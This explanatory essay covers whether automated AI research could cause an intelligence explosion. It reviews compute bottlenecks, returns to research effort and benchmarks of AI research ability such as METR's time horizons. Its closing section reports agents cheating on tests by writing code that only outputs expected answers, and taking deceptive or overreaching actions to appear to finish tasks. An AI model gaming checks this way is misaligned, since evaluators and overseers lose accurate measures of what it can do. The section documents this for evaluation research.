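Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate that figure from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying far more compute per employee, while one that needs both in fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted this equation to 27 company-years of data:

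ln(research compute/staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage/price of compute)

The estimate rests on the assumption that each company chose the cheapest mix of people and chips for the research it wanted to do. Staff numbers came from a business database, compute figures from Epoch AI's records of notable models, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. Wages came from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites.

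The baseline model, which uses raw computing power, gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between labour and compute. This means that when labour became 1% more expensive relative to compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. If this estimate is right, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and a fixed supply of compute would not limit how far research can grow.

Whitfill and Wu then considered the possibility that researchers learn mainly from experiments close in size to the largest models. In that case, progress depends on how many of these experiments a company can run, which depends on its research compute divided by the compute used for training. They adjusted the equation for the size of training runs and estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the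 elasticity is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing unless the company could also run more large experiments.

Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, which can support both answers because the price of an experiment depends on its size. A unit of computing power was getting cheaper, so the growing share looks like a switch to the cheaper input. But models grew so fast that an experiment near frontier size became more expensive, even relative to wages. If companies spend a growing share of their budget on something whose price is rising, they probably cannot replace it easily.

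The weakest part of the data is research compute, for which Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The estimated elasticity would change if the true ratio shifted over the decade, but not if the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor throughout.

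This assumption weakens the result of −0.10 in particular. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier-size experiments a company can run never changes, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate "badly wrong". Training compute also appears on both sides of their adjusted equation, once as a control and once, divided by three, in the ratio they want to explain. So the equation would fit closely almost regardless of the truth, and the estimate depends mainly on changes in staff numbers.

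The estimate of 2.58 is also uncertain. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 means that labour and compute are complements and that research speed has a ceiling. At 0.89, with equal weights, the ceiling would be more than 300 times the present speed, and the margin of error for that estimate includes values slightly above 1.

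The study shows that the disagreement depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, but it doesn't settle whether they do. Whitfill and Wu have since joined Cunningham and colleagues in writing the paper that calls their findings inconclusive. That paper proposes giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Because this would be expensive, the paper suggests varying AI labour instead of human labour. Asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still.

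### Getting more from the same chips

Those who doubt that compute will be a severe bottleneck point out that researchers can learn more from the chips they have. Forethought argues that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such, and that software progress reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a laboratory can train twice as many such models on the same chips. The number of experiments can then grow along with research labour, even if the number of chips stays fixed.

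The objection is that the frontier moves as well. Whitfill and Wu note that a better method makes the full training run more effective by the same proportion, so a laboratory can still run only the same number of near-frontier experiments. Smaller experiments avoid this problem only if their results predict what will happen in a large model. In that case, a researcher who can learn the same thing from a model trained with a thousandth of the compute can run a thousand experiments instead of one.

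A fixed reduction of this kind would make research faster but would not remove the bottleneck. To continue speeding up on the same chips, researchers would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from experiments that are small relative to the frontier. Chan and colleagues note that people can already extrapolate from very small scales and that further research might improve the methods. They also warn that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works as frontier models grow.

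Forethought points out that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly. If these experiments had been indispensable, algorithms should have improved more slowly, but Forethought sees no such slowdown. This is good evidence against a strict need for frontier-size experiments, but weaker evidence about what would happen with fixed compute, because laboratories could run ever more small and medium-sized experiments during those years and also hired many more researchers.

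Better choice of experiments could save compute too. A team with plenty of AI labour could think through a hundred designs, run the five that look best and stop any run as soon as its results look poor. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Elasticity estimates from the wider economy miss such effects because they reflect hiring more workers rather than better ones.

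Eight guesses cannot establish the size of the effect. Judgement can also only do so much without evidence, and researchers run experiments partly because good ideas often fail for reasons nobody foresaw. An AI system has to learn from earlier results to choose experiments well, and those results took compute to produce.

A third way to save compute is to waste less of it on bugs. When Anthropic's training jobs were crashing, for example, Claude quickly diagnosed the problem, which presumably let the jobs resume much sooner. But if bugs waste a fifth of a laboratory's experiment compute, eliminating all of them yields 1.25 times as many useful experiments, with no further gain after that. AI systems are also still unreliable on the hardest bugs. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

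Forethought concludes that the elasticity for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, high enough that a shortage of compute would hardly slow progress until AI labour had grown enormously. It still gives only a 10–40% chance that software improvements could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. Forethought calls the piece a rough research note, and its elasticity estimate rests largely on a judgement that ceilings on the speed-up below about 30 times are implausible.

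### Methods that work only at large scale

Even if small experiments were perfectly informative, a laboratory might need more training compute to benefit from the results, because a new method may save a great deal of compute in a large model but almost none in a small one. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in pretraining, where better algorithms multiplied efficiency by about 1.5 each year at small scale and by 2.5 at the frontier. Over five years, those rates would make small models roughly eight times as efficient and frontier models almost 100 times as efficient.

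This bears on the hope for smaller experiments, because researchers who tested such a method only on small models might discard it. It also weakens the usual way of calculating software progress, in which a method that doubles efficiency is worth as much as doubling the chips, whatever the size of the model. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

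Here A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose a laboratory has 10 units of training compute. If its researchers improve the algorithms from 5 to 10, capability doubles from 50 to 100. If they improve them further, to 20 or 1,000, even with the help of many AI researchers, capability stays at 100 until the laboratory gets more chips.

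Real algorithms are unlikely to hit such a hard limit, and Cunningham and colleagues also give another possible explanation for the historical pattern. Laboratories expected their compute to keep growing, so they had good reason to focus on methods that work best in very large models. They could look for methods that suit the chips they already had if their compute stopped growing. If this explanation is right, the difference between 1.5 and 2.5 times a year partly reflects what researchers were looking for, and it exaggerates how much future software progress depends on new hardware.

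## When faster research feeds on itself

If AI made a laboratory ten times as fast at everything it does but never sped it up further, each year would bring ten years of progress at the old pace. Ord points out that even this could be dangerously fast, but the rate of progress would stay constant.

The speed-up could instead keep growing. If this year's models made next year's research even faster, the second year might bring as much progress as 20 years at the old pace, and the third as much as 40. Good expected this kind of process, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that later improvements may be harder to find than earlier ones. If the difficulty grows quickly enough, research slows down even when machines do all of it.

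### Growing effort against harder ideas

Economists have a standard equation for this contest, which Charles Jones published in 1995 as part of a model of economic growth. Applied to AI, it is:

growth rate of A = k × E^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of software, which doubles when the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves. E is research effort, and k is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how strongly progress responds to effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve software twice as fast. Economists usually assume λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5 and effort stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 29%.

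In this model, a one-time increase in research effort speeds up progress only temporarily. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a laboratory that went from 1,000 researchers to 10,000 would at first improve its software four times as fast, but by the time the software was 16 times better, growth would be back at the old rate. To keep growth steady, a laboratory has to keep adding effort. Frontier companies' staff did grow two- to threefold each year from 2023 to 2025, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

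Now suppose that AI supplies all the research effort and the number of chips stays fixed. E then rises in proportion to A, as in Ord's formula for AI labour. Replacing E with A in the equation gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, because the growth rate then rises as software improves, and it slows if λ is smaller. Researchers usually state the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. Each time effort doubles, software can double r times before the growth rate falls back to its starting level. When AI does the research, each doubling of software also doubles effort. If r = 1.2, the added effort is enough for 1.2 further doublings of software, so growth speeds up, but if r = 0.8, it is enough for only 0.8 of a doubling, so growth slows.

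With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, r is 1.2. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes 93% as long. The times form a geometric series, and even infinitely many of them add up to a finite total:

1 + 0.93 + 0.93² + ... = 1/(1 − 2^(−0.1)) ≈ 15

The model therefore reaches its limit after about 15 times the first doubling time. With λ = 0.4, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last. The table gives the total time as a multiple of the first doubling time.

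| Improvement in software | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold (3 doublings) | 2.8 | 3 | 3.2 |
| About 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 7.5 | 10 | 13.9 |
| About 1 million-fold (20 doublings) | 11.2 | 20 | 41.8 |
| About 1 billion-fold (30 doublings) | 13.1 | 30 | 97.5 |

The three cases look much alike at first, although their outcomes eventually differ greatly. To tell them apart after software had improved eightfold, someone would have to distinguish 2.8 from 3.2 doubling times, and measurements of software progress are nowhere near that precise.

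### Where the equation stops fitting

Using the equation doesn't require believing that software will become infinitely good, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this. He treats the point at which the equation predicts it as the latest time by which factors outside the equation must take over. Physical limits could be one such factor. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 because there is a limit to what any computer can do, but they don't know how much progress is possible before then.

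The step from A to E is also open to doubt, because it depends on how software improves. If models become cheaper to run, the laboratory gets more AI researchers and the step is sound. If they become cheaper to train, the laboratory gets better AI researchers, and the step requires an estimate of how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that this number rises in proportion to A, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Converting in the other direction is also uncertain, since a huge number of mediocre researchers might never match one genius.

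Another simplification is that AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, doubling A less than doubles total effort. Let φ (phi) be the percentage by which effort rises when software improves by 1%. Progress then accelerates only if r × φ is greater than 1. With full automation, φ is 1 and the condition is again r > 1. If r is 1.2, a φ of 0.5 makes r × φ equal 0.6, so progress slows, while a φ of 0.9 makes it 1.08, so progress accelerates. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold by automating more of its work, even if ideas remained just as hard to find.

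The equation also holds the number of chips fixed, which leaves out a second source of growth, and it sets no limit on how much extra researchers can speed up progress. It implies that an infinite number of researchers would make software infinitely good at once, even though some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the present level of software limits how much extra researchers can add. This version is more realistic but harder to fit to data.

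### Estimates of r

Measuring r for AI requires data on how fast software improved and how much effort went into it. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho surveyed ways of doing this in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the question for AI in Forethought's March 2025 report on a software intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite both for the finding that, with research effort held constant, better software does not make further software progress accelerate (β is above zero). Any acceleration therefore has to come from the effort that AI adds.

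Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates AI progress after AI has automated AI research. It assumes that compute stays constant, that research labour is proportional to the level of software, and that software and additional compute each account for half of recent AI progress. Under the last assumption, software would have to improve twice as fast as it does now to keep overall progress at its recent pace without new chips.

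The most detailed later estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and language models. For each field, they took an existing estimate of how fast software had improved and used the number of published papers in a database as a proxy for research effort. They then calculated the values of λ and β that best fit both.

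The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% interval for language models, the range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten, is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. Both extend below 1, so although the evidence leans towards acceleration, in those two fields it is also compatible with progress that fades.

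Chan and colleagues calculate what these estimates would mean after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software would take about 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, research would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

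That average λ of 1.40 looks too high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of progress by 2.6, while duplicated work should keep the gain at or below a factor of two. The ratio r can still be right if β is too high by the same proportion, but the timetable depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. If both were half as large, r would not change and the model would still forecast acceleration, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17.

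Counting papers is also a crude way to measure effort. Many language models use residual connections, which owe much to computer vision research, but the count for language models leaves that research out. Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, based on OpenAI's spending and staff. If software improves at a steady rate, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimated that OpenAI's compute had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, and they gave compute two-thirds of the weight in measuring research effort. Software efficiency had grown about threefold a year. These figures give an r of about 0.96, just under the threshold.

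They add a correction that matters more than the choice of method. The second method attributes software progress to people and compute together, but in a software-driven explosion only the AI workforce grows. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research output, as in the Cobb–Douglas formula, the relevant figure is a third of r. All of their central estimates then fall below 1, and the top of the interval for language models drops to about 1.1.

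Other errors could make estimates of r too low or too high. Including academic research would raise r, because it probably grows more slowly than research inside companies, and the same progress would then have come from slower growth in total effort. Most estimates also omit gains made after pretraining, which makes r too low. But all the data come from years when training compute grew enormously, so methods that work only at large scale may have made r look too high. Jones's equation comes from economies that grow by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that multiplies by thousands.

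Taken together, these estimates don't show that r is above 1 in the sense that matters. They do make it unreasonable to rule out.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Full automation is still hypothetical, but partly automated research could already meet the condition r × φ > 1. Cunningham and colleagues call this *self-sustaining acceleration*: AI keeps speeding up AI progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and training compute. They split φ into two parts that can in principle be measured separately:

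r × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better software) > 1

The estimate of r divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so r is ln(3)/ln(3), or 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Comparing past models' scores with their training compute shows that one more point takes roughly 15% more compute. They assume that 15% better software would also add one point. With r at 1, a one-point improvement is enough to sustain the feedback loop only if it makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point above Opus 4.7, so that upgrade alone would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

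No one has directly measured how much productivity rises with each point, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly found that AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey, published with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. The loop would have needed a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that it was not yet that strong, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

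Several of these inputs could be wrong enough to reverse the comparison. The paper also lists a 2026 estimate by Ho that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted. With that figure, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold only about 7% per point, below the 9%. The 9% is also an average. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the gain would be 19% per point over those eight.

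But the 9% is almost certainly too high as a measure of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues think that staff overestimated their own productivity, and labour is only one of the inputs to research. With a labour exponent of 0.3, the illustrative value used earlier in the Cobb–Douglas formula, four times as much labour would yield only 1.5 times as much research. That is an increase of less than 3% per point, or about 5% if all of it came in the last eight points. Both figures are below even the lower threshold of 7%. If labour matters about as little as this example assumes, the conclusion that the loop did not sustain itself over this period is more secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests.

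A test by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, also suggests that the returns to extra AI labour diminish quickly. The task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. AI agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. People's returns fell much more slowly, and each additional 1% of speed cost them an estimated $2,500 or so. The agents' results come from a single run on a single problem, so they are weak evidence about research in general.

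If the software loop is too weak to sustain itself, revenue could make up the difference. A better model brings in revenue, which the company spends on more chips and data to build another better model. In the fuller version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of such economic loops to that of the software loop. If the software loop had a strength of 0.6 and the economic loops 0.5, neither would sustain itself alone, but their combined strength of 1.1 would exceed the threshold of 1. Progress by this route would be slower, because new chips need factories, power and buildings. Outsiders could also see it more easily.

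An acceleration might also be confined to a narrow set of abilities. To keep the software loop going, AI systems only have to get better at improving algorithms, not at managing a business or treating patients. Cunningham and colleagues expect a near-term acceleration to be concentrated in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. It could still spread, for instance if a narrow system found a way for models to learn from far less data.

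### The time it takes to go round once

In the equations so far, each improvement starts helping as soon as it exists, but in practice someone must first write the code, train the model and put it to work. Ord calls the time this full cycle takes the *generation time*, and shows that it largely determines how explosive the process can become.

He illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and AI systems take over the research behind this. Once the computers are twice as fast, the AI systems running on them also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many of them fit into 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... = 4 years.

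Capability cannot become infinite in finite time if the generation time has a minimum above zero, however large each improvement is. For example, if a system's capability starts at 2 and is squared every six months, after five years it is a number with 309 digits, but it is still finite and remains so at every later date. Ord proves more generally that capability can become infinite in finite time only if the generation times shrink towards zero fast enough to have a finite sum. The size of each improvement hardly matters, as long as the improvements add up without limit.

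He therefore distinguishes *super-exponential* growth, whose percentage rate keeps rising, from *singular* growth, which also heads for infinity at a fixed date. Suppose some measure of capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on. It would be about 310 times its original level after a year, but it would never reach infinity. Under the standard equation, rising growth rates always point to a singularity, but they no longer do once the loop takes a minimum time.

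Generation times also make the 17-month timetable of Chan and colleagues hard to meet in practice. Its third doubling takes 2.6 months, less than a three-month training run. By the time progress is ten times as fast, software doubles about every two weeks, so each three-month run would have to produce a model with software about 100 times better than the last one's. Laboratories might shorten or avoid some of these runs, but the equation simply assumes that they would.

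Ord thinks a plausible explosion would begin at the human-driven pace of progress. As AI took over more of the work, the generation time would fall and growth would speed up. Once the generation time could fall no further, growth would settle at a much higher but steady percentage rate. Progress would finally level off as the systems approached some limit, which might be the best possible intelligence or only the best that current chips, algorithms or training data allow.

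His results also limit what a measurement like that of Cunningham and colleagues can establish. A strength above 1 over the past year is evidence of an explosion, but the strength could fall next year, and a value below 1 could rise. Ord advises watching how the value changes and how far the generation time can fall, and suggests that governments might require companies to report generation times. (He also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β, so his values are not comparable with those above.)

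Whether progress appears to be accelerating also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating for players. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that AI progress is accelerating means little unless it comes with a scale and a reason for choosing it.

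### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the historical data. They propose experiments, in which a researcher can change one thing and hold the rest constant.

Ho and Whitfill first want to know how much software progress comes from data. Past improvements usually changed the algorithm and the training data together, and statistics on published papers cannot reliably separate their effects. An experiment could train old and new algorithms on both old and new data. If most of the gain came from the data, they would lower their estimate of the chance of an explosion, since a larger research staff would not necessarily find better data.

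Like Cunningham and colleagues, they would also assign computing budgets at random and compare how much each researcher improves the software. The results could be used directly in the correction that pushed r below 1. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research output, teams with a tenth of the compute should make about a fifth as much progress. If they made half as much instead, compute would account for only about 30% of output. The central estimate of r for language models would then fall from 1.9 to 1.3 rather than to about 0.6, so one well-run trial could move the best estimate across the threshold of 1.

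They also propose scaling experiments, which would take methods discovered in small training runs and test whether they still work in large ones.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that such experiments would reveal much that machine learning research does not already cover. The reader would rather study what stops AI from doing the necessary research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data and its inability to keep learning on the job. That work would help predict when AI could take over the research, but not whether progress would then speed up or fade, because progress in a fully automated laboratory would still slow down if r were 0.8.

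Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the dispute. Researchers would still need a model to interpret the results, and even a laboratory's best small-scale trial may not predict what happens at the frontier. A direct test would take as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

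## Indicator one: tests of research ability

None of these feedback loops can start until AI systems can do the research. Testers usually measure that ability by giving an AI agent (a language model with software that lets it use a computer over many steps) a research task and scoring the result. How much a good score proves depends on how well people do on the same task and how the tester decides whether an answer is right.

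### Experts and agents on the same problems

RE-Bench, a test that METR released in November 2024, gave people and AI agents the same seven problems in machine learning engineering. One was to make a kernel run faster, and another was to predict the best settings for a larger model using only small experiments. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. A solution scored 0 if it was no better than the starting code and 1 if it matched a strong reference solution, and partial progress earned a score in between.

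With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with a total of 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents. An agent could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, and METR counted only the best of its attempts. In two hours, an agent could therefore try many ideas while a person was still learning the code, but it gained much less from additional hours.

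The models in that comparison are long out of date. The lesson about time budgets still holds, because an agent's score on a short problem is weak evidence of how well it would do with a week to work.

### Rebuilding a published result

A published paper describes a complete research project with a known outcome, so testers can check an agent's work against it. In the easier kind of test, the agent also gets the original code. CORE-Bench, which Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues created in 2024, has 270 such tasks drawn from 90 papers. The agent has to install the code, get it to run and answer questions about the results.

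In December 2025 Kapoor declared CORE-Bench solved, after Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with the benchmark's own agent software but 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. When he and his colleagues checked the answers by hand, the score rose to 95%. About two-thirds of the improvement came from changing the software around the model, and the rest from correcting the marking. A low score can therefore be caused by problems with the agent software or the marking, as well as by a weak model.

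OpenAI's PaperBench is harder because the agent has to write all the code itself. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) chose 20 papers from a 2024 machine learning conference and worked with their authors to divide each into small requirements, 8,316 in total. A language model then marked the agents' work against these requirements. The best agent at the time scored 21%. On three of the papers, people with PhDs in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for OpenAI's model o1.

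Reproducing a paper tests how well an agent can carry out a plan, including working out the many details that papers leave out. But the agent doesn't have to choose the question, decide which comparison would answer it or find out which ideas are dead ends, because the original researchers already did. Newer models may also have been trained on the paper, or on a later one that builds on it. A perfect score would show that AI could take over much of a research engineer's work, but not that it could have done the original research.

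### Making a training program faster

Speed is easier to check than a research finding, since the tester only has to time the program and confirm that the trained model is still good enough. Anthropic gives its models code that trains a small language model and tells them to make the code run as fast as possible. Its models achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

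METR's NanoGPT test produced much smaller numbers. It was based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train that small model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster.

The two tasks differ in how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. In the speedrun, volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR's agents started from a record set in March 2026, near the end of that effort, so a 52-fold speed-up was no longer possible. Laboratories' own training code is probably more like the speedrun's than like the code in Anthropic's task, because skilled engineers have worked on it for years. For instance, AlphaEvolve's faster kernel reduced Gemini's training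 time by only 1%. The rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speed-up is good evidence that Anthropic's models became much better at this kind of work, but it does not mean that a laboratory could train its next model 52 times as fast.

METR also used the speedrun to compare what agents and people achieve for the same money. It defines the *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The six models METR tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300.

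These figures depend on an uncertain estimate that each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 in human labor. METR interviewed two of the contest's most active contributors and had a language model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours per 1% gain, which METR priced at $150 an hour. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original.

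OpenAI has a self-improvement index that combines several tasks into one score. Any such index depends on how its tasks are weighted. If writing kernels and debugging failed experiments each counted for half, a model that went from 50% to 90% on kernels and stayed at 30% on debugging would raise its index from 40 to 60. The higher score would hide that debugging still held research back. This could matter in practice, since GPT-6 still fails some of the research debugging tasks that Chan and colleagues describe.

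### How METR computes a time horizon

A speed-up of a training program and a score for reproducing papers are in different units, so they can't be compared directly. METR's time horizon puts varied tasks on one scale by measuring how long each takes a skilled person. The method relies on a finding in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the time human experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

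The calculation starts with how long each task takes people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and usually gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

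An agent then makes six independent attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the probability of success for a task of any length. One way to write this logistic curve is:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. For an 80% chance of success, (t/h)^b must be 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b).

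METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Those two points imply that b is about 0.58, which makes the curve quite flat. On this curve, the model would have about a one-in-three chance at a task that takes a person 16 hours. An employer who needs work to be right four times out of five would care about the 27-minute horizon, while someone who can run the agent several times and recognise a correct answer could use it for much longer tasks.

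A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon does not mean it has an even chance at each one. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than people. A set of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems does not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one.

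The horizon is also based on how long tasks take people who are new to a project. A contractor who has never seen a program may need two hours for a repair that its regular maintainer could make much faster. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks with two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer.

### When the longest tasks are too short

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's values up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

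| Model and release date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version, 2026) | at least 16 hours |

The rise is far too large to be an artifact of the method, but individual values are much less certain. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes on its original set of tasks, and the same model's horizon at 3 hours 34 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1, the larger set that METR (2026) introduced in January. METR then found a mistake in its curve fitting, and correcting it lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, which is consistent with the three hours in Lee's list.

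The uncertainty is larger still for the strongest models. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee points out that the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so METR could no longer put a firm upper bound on its ability. A forum post titled *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* explains why the many short tasks don't help. Opus 4.6 succeeded 94% of the time on tasks of roughly 16 minutes to an hour, so its 98% success on 82 tasks of under four minutes adds almost no information. A more precise estimate requires tasks that the model completes about half the time, and METR had few of those left.

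Time Horizon 1.1 was an attempt to fix this. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Even so, METR conceded that the newest models failed at relatively few of them, and it now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The figure of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview therefore reflects the limit of what the tasks can reliably measure, and the model might be slightly better than Opus 4.6 or several times better.

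The forum post recommends adding longer tasks, but these are expensive. If three people each need 40 hours for a task, METR has to pay for 120 hours of skilled work to measure how long that one task takes humans, and for more if some of them fail. Failures also distort the scale, because METR averages only successful attempts. If most people fail a task and a lucky few finish it in ten hours, it counts as a ten-hour task, although it is harder than that.

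In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR timed a sample of people that was too small and unrepresentative, and that its tasks are too artificial to provide much evidence about real work. He draws on METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: a program scores every task, no other people or agents are involved, and few tasks require careful use of a scarce resource or penalize mistakes.

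The artificial tasks are a more serious problem than the sample. If METR's contractors were twice as slow as typical experts on every task, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but they would still grow at the same rate. The effect of the artificial tasks, however, may change over time. Developers train models by trial and error on work that a program can check, and METR chose its tasks because a program can check them. Horizons could therefore grow much faster than ability at other work, which would make the trend misleading.

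METR's findings give some support to this worry. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. Witkin still goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the graph, because a model that can do in an afternoon what takes a newcomer a full day can be very useful for AI research, even if someone else has to define the job.

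### Counting the attempts that cheat

An agent can also pass an automatic test without doing the task. For example, an agent that finds the scoring program may write code that only produces the expected answers. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag possible cheating, and several people review the flagged attempts. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that some apparently successful attempts at long tasks turned out to be cheating, and that agents faced with hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to finish them or appear to finish them.

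In June 2026, METR calculated three different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated, and it did not consider the figures robust.

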